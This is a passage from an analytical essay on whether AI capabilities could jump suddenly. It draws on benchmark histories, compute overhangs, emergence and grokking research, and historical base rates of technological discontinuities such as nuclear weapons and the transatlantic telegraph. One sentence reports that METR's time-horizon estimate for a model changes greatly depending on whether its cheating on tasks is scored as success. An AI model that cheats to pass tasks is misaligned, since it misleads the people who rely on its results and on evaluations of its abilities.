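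*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported the 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the original kind, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the 91%. The low score on ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the end of July, four times the previous record. So the rise from under 1% to 62.7% took about half a year, but it had at least two intermediate stages, at roughly 7.5% and 30%.

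Part of the rise came from the way people ran the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with similar settings. A jump like this involves no new model, but anyone who uses the better settings benefits from it. It also means that a model's abilities can be well above its published scores.

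The ARC tests are also more likely than most to show leaps. Their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so scores start near zero. Broader measures moved much less. ARC Prize considered GPT-6 Astra another step-function change, but Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that it scored only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The FrontierMath test changed along with the models. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which raised all models' scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the source of the June figures, puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, so much of the rise since early 2026 came before Fable 5. Scores still rose faster than traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had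 expected. At one point they gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98%.

If one missing method explained these gains, the best systems should depend heavily on it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes contest entries that scored about 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, and attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training. This is good evidence about the final gains but weaker evidence about the earlier ones, because Frieder started from a capable language model that already incorporated years of other people's ideas.

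### Overhangs and rapid copying

An overhang is a large existing supply of a resource, usually computing power, that a new method can use immediately. AlexNet benefited from a small overhang. Its makers trained it in about a week on two graphics cards designed for computer games, and anyone copying the method could buy the same cards.

A developer that has just trained a large model has enough chips to run many copies of it. For each token in training, the chips compute a prediction and then work out how to adjust the model, which takes about three times as much computation in total as the prediction alone. Chips that trained a model on *D* tokens could therefore produce about 3*D* tokens in the same time. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days, the chips could afterwards produce 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for about 116,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each.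 The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at writing text one token at a time. AI Impacts describes a stronger version of the argument, in which searching for a good design takes far more computing power than training one system, so whoever completed the search could then train and run vast numbers of systems.

AI Impacts replies that nearly every product costs a lot to develop and much less to copy, and that software has always cost almost nothing to copy. If this were enough to cause a jump, jumps would be common. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. So copying can amplify a jump but can't cause one.

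The reply fails if the chips were previously running much worse software. AI Impacts accepts this. It wrote that human-level software would be far better than whatever existing hardware was running, and might spread to much of that hardware quickly. The jump would then come from the new method, and copying would turn one system into a large workforce within days.

It can also fail when the earlier version was nearly as good but couldn't work alone. Suppose a company has 10,000 people who can each supervise five AI agents. It can use only 50,000 agents, however many chips it has. If a slightly better model no longer needs supervision, the number of chips becomes the limit, and the workforce could grow several times over without any leap in ability. AI Impacts partly answers this by arguing that there is no single point at which machines become competitive with people, because people and tasks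 vary. Supervision would then disappear from one kind of work after another, unless a company or a regulator dropped the requirement for everything at once.

A new method also has to be cheap enough to run in many copies. Running o3 at its higher setting on ARC Prize's 100 hidden puzzles cost $456,000, about 900 times what ARC Prize would have paid people to solve them. Existing chips could run very few copies at that price. Such costs can fall quickly. Frieder compressed an open model until it ran on a single workstation card. It scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-6 Astra had three months earlier in the standard set-up, where the test cost $26,000. The comparison is rough, because Frieder built the system specially for the contest. But it suggests that a method too expensive to spread at first may become cheap within months, and that the chips will have been running intermediate versions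 in the meantime.

Leading developers are also unlikely to leave much useful computing power idle. AI Impacts points out that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it. A new method would mostly take chips away from slightly older AI systems, and the gain would be the difference between what the new and older systems achieve with those chips.

### How scoring can create a jump

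An ability is emergent if, on a given test, it is near zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation after seeing a few examples among the cases that Jason Wei and colleagues collected in 2022. Some of these jumps result from how the test score is calculated.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^20. The table shows six models, each making half as many errors per step as the one before.

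| Model | Success on one step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 78% |

At 99% per step, the model would complete 82% of the tasks. Anyone who tested only whole tasks would see almost no successes from the first two models and then a sudden rise, even though every model improved by the same factor. The formula also shows why time horizons can grow so quickly. A model with 90% success per step has an even chance of completing about seven steps, while a model with 99% has an even chance of completing 69. In real tasks, a mistake is less likely to cause failure, because an agent can often notice and correct it.

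A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a test that reports only whether an underlying score exceeds a threshold, so a tiny improvement near the threshold can turn failure into success. Mixing easy and hard questions can also mislead. If a model gets worse at the easy ones while improving at the hard ones, its total score stays flat for a while and then rises abruptly.

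The rules for what counts as success can matter just as much. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals well over a year of progress.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities might be a "mirage" created by the choice of measure. When they replaced all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer matched exactly, with the probability a model gave to the correct tokens, many of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. The finding made people much more careful about claims of emergence, and it is still a good reason to check any reported jump against a continuous measure.

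A jump that comes from how a task is scored may still matter to users. Someone who needs all 20 steps gets little from a system that finishes 12% of the time, unless failures are easy to spot. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds cause jumps in value, giving the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. This argument holds if people can foresee the threshold and know how to reach it by spending more. Developers can do so to some extent by using more computing power on each answer, as OpenAI did with o3.

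A sudden jump could also occur in jobs that require many skills. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to replace a driver, it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths earlier, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But it concedes that people can't use every strength this way; a computer's speed, for instance, is of little use to a human driver.

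### Abrupt learning during training

Some sudden changes are not caused by how a test is scored. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On one task, a network got almost all its training examples right within a thousand training steps, but did badly on new examples until close to a million steps, when it became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who had stopped training after ten thousand steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

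Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that such a network had learned to add on the clock by using waves of different frequencies. This method developed gradually while the network's answers to new questions were still poor, and the answers improved abruptly only when the network shed what it had memorised. So even a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause that researchers could in principle measure. Grokking is clearest in small networks that see the same few examples thousands of times, so it is an uncertain guide to models that see most of their training text only once or a few times.

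Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance differences between training runs can be another source of abruptness. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the random order of their data, yet they fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and those that failed. The share of successful networks rose gradually with network size.

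Suppose, for example, that failing networks score 5%, successful ones score 95%, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%. But someone who trains only one network of each size, as is usual with expensive models, may well see scores of 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, and conclude that the ability appears abruptly at the third size.

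Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so the mirage explanation cannot explain this case. They found something similar in language models with half a billion parameters. After resetting part of the model, they retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them succeeded. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded consistently at 10%.

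These results challenge both sides of the debate about emergence. An individual model either has the ability or lacks it, but there is no particular size at which models gain it. The addition experiments did show one true threshold, since the smallest networks never succeeded and two distinct groups then appeared at once. That threshold was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a developer who noticed the first rare successes would have had some warning.

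Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of abilities that appear abruptly. They studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size and copies saved throughout each run. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

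At the time of the jump, the model's attention went from being spread almost evenly over the earlier text to being concentrated on the relevant places. To test whether this change caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it. That alone recovered most of the improvement. In a separate artificial task, they nudged attention towards the correct pattern from the start, and the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. The jump was therefore abrupt because the pattern was hard to find, and a different network design could make it less abrupt.

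*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in the internal workings of single models. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

Abrupt abilities are only partly predictable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs two numbers, the chance that a training run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Both changed fairly smoothly with model size in their experiments, so many small runs could help estimate them. But a company usually trains only one copy of its largest model, and even with a correct forecast of a 60% chance of success, it would not know whether that run would succeed.

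A sudden gain in one skill also doesn't imply a jump in general intelligence. Suppose a model could learn 10,000 separate skills and had a 50% chance of learning each, independently of the others. It would usually learn between 4,900 and 5,100, within 2% of the average, even if it learned every skill suddenly. For overall ability to jump, many skills would have to depend on the same missing piece. The copying patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied are shared pieces of this kind, but they support simple skills in small models, and nobody has yet shown that general reasoning depends on one.

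## How often technologies have jumped in the past

The probability of a jump in AI is hard to estimate from mechanisms alone. Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Bensinger doubted that the history of ships can teach us much about minds, so a base rate may be only a starting point. Two projects have tried to estimate the base rate for jumps in technology. Researchers at AI Impacts searched for jumps and measured them in detail, while the forecaster Nuño Sempere took fifty technologies from a list and judged each quickly.

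### The search for jumps

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. For each technology they investigated, they chose one or more measures of progress and looked for historical data. Progress in cotton gins, for example, could be measured by the cotton cleaned per worker per day or by the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton. They skipped measures that were likely to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas and did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

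To measure how far a new record was ahead of its trend, the researchers needed a past rate of progress. They assumed progress followed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed another curve, and favoured the exponential when in doubt. For the rate, they used the average between the first and last points of the period, not a fitted line. They kept the same expected rate after one surprising record, but started a new, faster trend after two in a row. They tested a record for a jump only if it had at least two earlier records to compare it with.

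The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend for British warships, which have the best records. But the growth of warships was closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

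### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, counts 88 jumps of at least ten years. Only 20 of them were robust, meaning that they broke a clear earlier trend. Fourteen were both robust and large, or worth at least a hundred years. Since one event can cause jumps in several measures, these fourteen come from ten events:

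| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
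| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists five more events that caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years' worth of progress, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa.

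The nuclear figure comes from counting doublings in explosive power per kilogram. A kilogram of the best explosive was as powerful as about 0.5 kilograms of TNT in the year 800 and 1.85 kilograms in 1942. That is a little under two doublings in 1,142 years, or about one every 600 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 kilograms of TNT per kilogram, eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 6,800 years at the old rate. Grace (2015) first estimated the jump at about 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that other ways of drawing the trend also give a jump of more than 3,000 years.

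There may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost around $10,000 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including the cost of the Manhattan Project. These prices are very uncertain, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares nuclear weapons with firebombing by cost per death. The post estimates that nuclear weapons were competitive during the war, even with development costs included, and about ten times cheaper by 1950. This is very fast progress, but far less abrupt than a jump equal to 7,000 years of earlier progress.

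The intercontinental missile jumped for a different reason. In 1945 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was an aircraft that averaged 288 knots. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, could do it at around 10,000. But a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so, like a thrown stone, it must start fast to go far. If one ignores the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance *R* at an average ground speed of

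√(*gR*/2),

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2,800 kilometres, roughly the narrowest crossing, this comes to about 7,200 knots. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives a similar figure of 7,000.

The aircraft record had been rising by about 18 knots a year, so a missile that could only just cross the ocean would already have been some 360 years ahead of the trend. Even if rockets had improved gradually, the first one able to cross the ocean would still have caused a large jump in the record. There would have been no jump if aircraft had already been that fast. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted the jump. The 1919 flight was similar, since aircraft had been getting faster for years but could not set the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

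### Where the jumps occurred

Most of the jumps were in single features of a product, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. AI Impacts classed 16 of its 38 trends this way, and they averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's overall performance, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day. These averaged 0.3 jumps, none of them large. Three trends, including the price of books, tried to capture overall value with costs taken into account, and they had no jumps. But three trends is a very small sample, and Grace notes that poor data on these measures made jumps easy to miss.

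A jump in one feature can be worth little. The first transatlantic telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cables. A very useful invention may also cause no measurable jump. Penicillin was much less unpleasant than the earlier syphilis drug but apparently not much more effective, and AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis cases or deaths.

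Differences in how much attention measures get may explain part of this pattern. Between 1841 and 1909, passenger lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular Atlantic crossing, and speeds rose in small steps. The biggest jump in that period was worth ten years of progress. Aircraft later broke the record in larger steps, when fewer people were trying to break it. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that jumps happen in measures that get little attention. Its *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives much the same explanation as Christiano, and adds that people who search hard for improvements usually find many small ones.

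Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the temperature record for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds, people who see AI jump once should expect progress to stay faster than before.

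Averaged over the trends, large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress. Rare jumps also accounted for a disproportionate share of progress in the imaginary field, where one step in a hundred covered half the total gain.

### Why the sample gives no simple frequency

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump. The researchers chose these trends because they looked as if they might contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that jump. The researchers also often studied only part of a technology's history and could have missed jumps outside it, though this error is smaller. The ten events also overlap. Four concern speed across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern* itself laid the second telegraph cable.

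The yearly rate of jumps depends on which years one includes. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any one year. Pooling every year of every trend gives only 0.02%, even counting jumps of all sizes, because a few trends go back many thousands of years with hardly any data.

Large jumps can seem rare or common depending on the measure. Their rate of 0.1% a year is low, but they account for 14% of progress, which is a large share. AI Impacts describes an "extremely low base rate for all technologies", while Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

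### Sempere's fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. The fifty entries range from aviation and cryptography to candle making, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere judged each technology mostly from its Wikipedia article, and concluded that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not.

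Twelve of the jumps were "big", which is 24% of the fifty. They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR, a method for copying DNA. Sempere guessed that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust jump, which leaves four, or 8% of the fifty. But Sempere thought the tests excluded real jumps for which good data no longer exist.

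A researcher from the AI Impacts project compared the two lists. Eight of Sempere's technologies appeared on both, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. That is slightly more than a third, which fits Sempere's guess, although eight cases are weak evidence. The researcher also warned that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it may include a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked, and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad entries.

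Sempere also looked at how long technologies took to jump. Eleven technologies jumped between 13 and 163 years after they began, or after 1750 if they were older. The average was 88 years, which suggests that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Including printing and the millennia before 1750 raises the average to 1,055 years and lowers the chance to 0.1% a year. Sempere preferred the later starting date because big jumps seem to have been uncommon before the Industrial Revolution.

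One reader objected that, with enough archives and hindsight, a researcher can make almost anything look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The reader thought it would be more useful to ask whether large groups had time to react. For example, progress in European ships may have been gradual for shipbuilders but was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that the survey didn't explain jumps away like this, and that it counted wartime radar as a jump even though radar went through several versions. The objection applies better to AI Impacts' method, which measures distance from a trend, not how prepared people were.

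### Printing, transistors and other disputed cases

Whether printing counts as a jump depends on judgement. Sempere counts Gutenberg's press as a big jump and was surprised that AI Impacts did not call the fall in book prices large and robust. AI Impacts did not do so because prices had apparently fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment, which made another steep fall less surprising. It is just as hard to judge whether the number of books produced jumped, because the early data have only one point per century. The change in growth rate is clearer, since book production went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 soon after the press appeared.

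Sempere suggested that printing had an overhang, because the Chinese had already invented it for a much harder script. A reader replied that European and Chinese printers almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's way of casting type had no Chinese precedent. Sempere then marked the overhang explanation as probably wrong.

Rohin Shah went through all twelve big jumps, warning that he knew little about most of the fields. He accepted printing, partly because so few people had been trying to improve book production. He rejected the transistor. Sempere meant the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, but the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and their advantages took decades to develop. Another reader pointed to William Nordhaus's data on the cost of computing, in which the rate of improvement hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared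 in 1959. Shah also rejected aviation, because the first aeroplane had little effect on anything most people cared about, and cars, because few people had yet tried to speed up their production. Counting generously, he accepted about five of the twelve: nuclear weapons, spaceflight, printing, rockets and aluminium. Those five are 10% of the fifty, close to Sempere's lower figure.

### Shah's reasons for a lower figure in AI

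Shah found 24% reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history. For the jump that worries people about AI, he thought the probability was well below 5%, at least before allowing for the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken. He gave four reasons:

- **Timing.** The jump has to come around the point where AI reaches roughly human level, not just anywhere in the history of AI.
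- **Effort.** Many people have worked on AI for about sixty years, so they have probably found most of the easy large gains already.
- **No visible cause.** Nobody could point to anything that should produce a jump, whereas people could arguably have predicted nuclear weapons and spaceflight from the physics.
- **Size.** The feared jump is far larger than those in the survey, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth.

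Shah's argument about effort has become stronger since 2021, because far more people and money now go into AI. His argument about causes is the weakest, and he himself suspected that it relied on hindsight. In at least two past cases, the lack of a visible cause would have wrongly reassured forecasters. According to AI Impacts, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible until a few years before their use. Physicists also understood the standard theory of superconductors to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, until a ceramic passed 90 in 1987.

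Shah's point about size applies only to the most extreme scenarios. He gave a higher probability to smaller jumps, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four. He also accepted that AI will matter more than most technologies, so a jump of ordinary size in some underlying trend could have a much larger effect.

### From a technology's lifetime to the next five years

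Percentages for a whole history have to be converted before they can help with a forecast for, say, the next five years. The simplest conversion makes three assumptions:

1. AI is a typical member of Sempere's list, so its chance of ever having a big jump is between 8% and 24%.
2. For a technology that will jump, the chance is the same every year until it does, at 1%.
3. AI's age makes no difference.

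A technology that will jump at some point then has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of doing so within any five years. Multiplying this by the chance that AI is such a technology gives the first two rows below. For the third row, Sempere raised both inputs to account for what is special about AI, and admitted having no principled method for doing so.

| Estimate | Ever jumps | Chance per year if it does | Within five years |
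|---|---|---|---|
| Lower figure | 8% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Upper figure | 24% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Sempere's figure for AI | 30% | 2% | 2.9% |

The third assumption is easy to improve. AI research is about 70 years old, and a technology that will eventually jump has a 0.99⁷⁰ = 49.5% chance of getting through its first 70 years without doing so. If AI has not yet had a big jump, that is mild evidence that it never will. By Bayes' rule, the upper figure of 24% falls to

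0.24 × 0.495 / (0.24 × 0.495 + 0.76) = 13.5%,

and the lower one falls from 8% to 4.1%. The five-year chances become 0.7% and 0.2%. Anyone who thinks AI has already had a big jump should leave this correction out.

Sempere raised the figure for AI partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. It had ten times as many parameters as the largest model before it. Critics replied that OpenAI had simply spent more to follow a trend it already knew about, and that the model's accuracy in predicting text was roughly on that trend. One critic imagined a secret trillion-dollar project, ten thousand times as expensive as the largest AI projects of the day. Computing power for AI, like time horizons, was growing so fast that even this project would have been slightly less than four years ahead.

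The estimate could also be higher. Another participant in the discussion argued that a jump in any strategically important ability, such as reasoning, writing or programming, would matter. If there were ten such abilities, each with an independent 0.4% chance of jumping within five years, the chance of at least one jump would be about 4%. Real abilities tend to improve together, which would lower that chance.

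The assumption of a constant chance per year is harder to defend, because AI may go through much more progress in the next five years than most technologies do in fifty. Shah asked whether a particular milestone would fall inside a jump, and the share of progress made in jumps is a better guide to that than the number of years. Among AI Impacts' trends with at least one large robust jump, such jumps accounted for 38% of progress on average. If 8% of technologies have such jumps, the chance that a given milestone falls inside one is 0.08 × 0.38, or about 3%. This assumes that the trends AI Impacts studied are typical of technologies that jump, and that the milestone is equally likely to fall at any point in a technology's progress. The estimate doesn't depend on the date, so if AI reaches human level within five years, the chance that it gets there in a large jump is still about 3% by this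 method, not the 0.4% in the table.

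## Criteria for judging which possible jumps are useful and likely

The 3% estimate treats AI as a typical technology. Researchers have proposed several features that make a technology more likely to jump, often while arguing about nuclear weapons. A forecaster could use these features to adjust the estimate for AI, but only if the features also predict jumps in cases other than the ones they were drawn from.

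A jump is more useful if it improves something people want overall and not just a single feature. AI Impacts found that large jumps are much more common in single features.

Six other criteria concern likelihood:

- Large headroom. If the physical limit is far above present technology, even a poor first version may beat everything before it. Grace used this to explain nuclear weapons.
- A new regime. Shah suggested that a technology based on different physics, or a different way of computing, is less tied to past trends than a larger version of the old technology.
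- Few parts to discover. Grace suggests that progress may be smoother when it depends on many parts, since their improvements average out.
- No slightly worse version that would pay first. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first.
- Little earlier effort. Christiano and Shah both expect fewer large gains where many people have already looked for them.
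- Quick deployment. Some people who expect jumps point out that a design that spreads at once leaves rivals and governments little time to respond.

### Records that changed little

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun. Its shells rose to 42,300 metres, nearly six times the height a balloon had reached in 1803, which advanced the altitude record by 227 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the gun was a poor weapon. It fired a small payload, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

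The usefulness criterion correctly rules out the Paris Gun, and it would also rule out a record on one test that an AI company spent a fortune to set. But it should not be applied to first versions alone, because the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was no use to travellers either. It should be applied to what people will be able to do with the technology within a few years, although that is harder to judge.

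### The energy in a uranium atom

Physicists measure the energy of single reactions in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and burning a carbon atom releases about four. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, compares energy per kilogram, giving 4.6 million joules for TNT and 80.6 trillion for uranium. A mole, or 6.02 × 10²³ atoms, of uranium weighs 0.238 kilograms, so each atom releases

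80.6 × 10¹² × 0.238 / (6.02 × 10²³) = 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules,

or about 200 million electronvolts. The same calculation gives about 11 electronvolts for a molecule of TNT. The uranium atom and the TNT molecule weigh nearly the same, so uranium holds roughly 18 million times as much energy by either count.

The first version's advantage depends on both the headroom and how much of it that version can use:

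advantage over the old technology = ratio of the two limits × share of the new limit reached.

The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which is only about 0.03% of the limit for fission. Most of its weight was casing and ordinary explosive, and only about a kilogram of its material split. The limit was so high that even a bomb this inefficient was thousands of times as powerful, by weight, as any earlier explosive.

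Physicists could have known much of this before 1939. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any molecular change, and perhaps a million times as much. By the 1930s, measurements of atomic masses showed that the particles in medium-sized nuclei are bound more tightly than those in uranium, by about 0.9 million electronvolts each. Uranium-235 has 235 of these particles, so splitting its nucleus into two medium-sized ones should release around 200 million electronvolts.

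Physicists lacked a way to release the energy on a large scale. Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 but did not know which element could sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in December 1938, and within months several teams showed that each fission frees more than one neutron on average. A forecaster who looked only at headroom could have expected a jump at any time from 1903, but also waiting for a known mechanism would still have given about six years' warning.

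Advance warning of the atomic bomb was vague. AI Impacts reports that the Manhattan Project scientists building it disagreed widely about its yield, and some expected it to fail completely. The group finds that until a major advance happens, experts usually disagree about which methods will work. Disagreement among AI researchers about a new method is therefore weak evidence about whether it will work.

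### Weak first versions

Christiano's argument depends on many people trying to build a technology, a slightly worse version being easier to build, and that version being worth nearly as much. For example, steam engines in the early eighteenth century wasted more than 99% of the heat in their coal, but mine owners still found them worth buying because coal was cheap at the pit. Engineers then improved steam engines for a century before anyone had a theory of them. According to AI Impacts, a fast sailing ship could still beat the first steamship that crossed the Atlantic.

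Aircraft also performed poorly at first. Grace gives the Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 as 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But its longest flight covered 852 feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Range had to grow almost ten-thousandfold, and it did so by 1919, doubling about every 14 months. Aircraft had also become much faster by then, so the first non-stop crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

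Christiano's argument also implies that jumps should occur where a slightly worse version is worthless, and history supports this. A telegraph cable that ends in mid-ocean is useless, as is a bridge that stops short of the far bank. The first Atlantic cable, the 1919 transatlantic flight and the George Washington Bridge all caused large jumps. These cases are a reasonably independent test, because the argument was about AI. But the jumps were narrow. Shorter cables were already profitable elsewhere, and AI Impacts found no jump in how much information telecommunications could carry and how far.

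Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Grace argues that weak ones were not an option, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. A reader objected that engineers can make nuclear weapons almost as small as they like, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the power of ten tons of TNT. Its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A badly made bomb could have been much weaker for its weight, but it would have used much of the same scarce uranium or plutonium. Weak versions were therefore physically possible but not much cheaper, and Christiano's argument depends on cost.

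AI Impacts explains differently why the first bomb was so good. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very little material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before the first test. Without this pressure, they would probably have built at least one device that was useless as a weapon. If so, a determined government could make the first version of some other technology unusually strong.

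Yudkowsky thinks gradualist arguments sound just as convincing in cases where they fail. His example is Steve Jobs, who he says could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, though he could offer enormous rewards. Ngo asked for evidence of this search and noted that Apple's share price looked healthy. Christiano replied that past technologies are a better guide to future technologies than differences between people are. His reply seems right, because engineers can build a slightly better version of last year's machine, which a company can't do with its founder.

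### New regimes, parts and earlier effort

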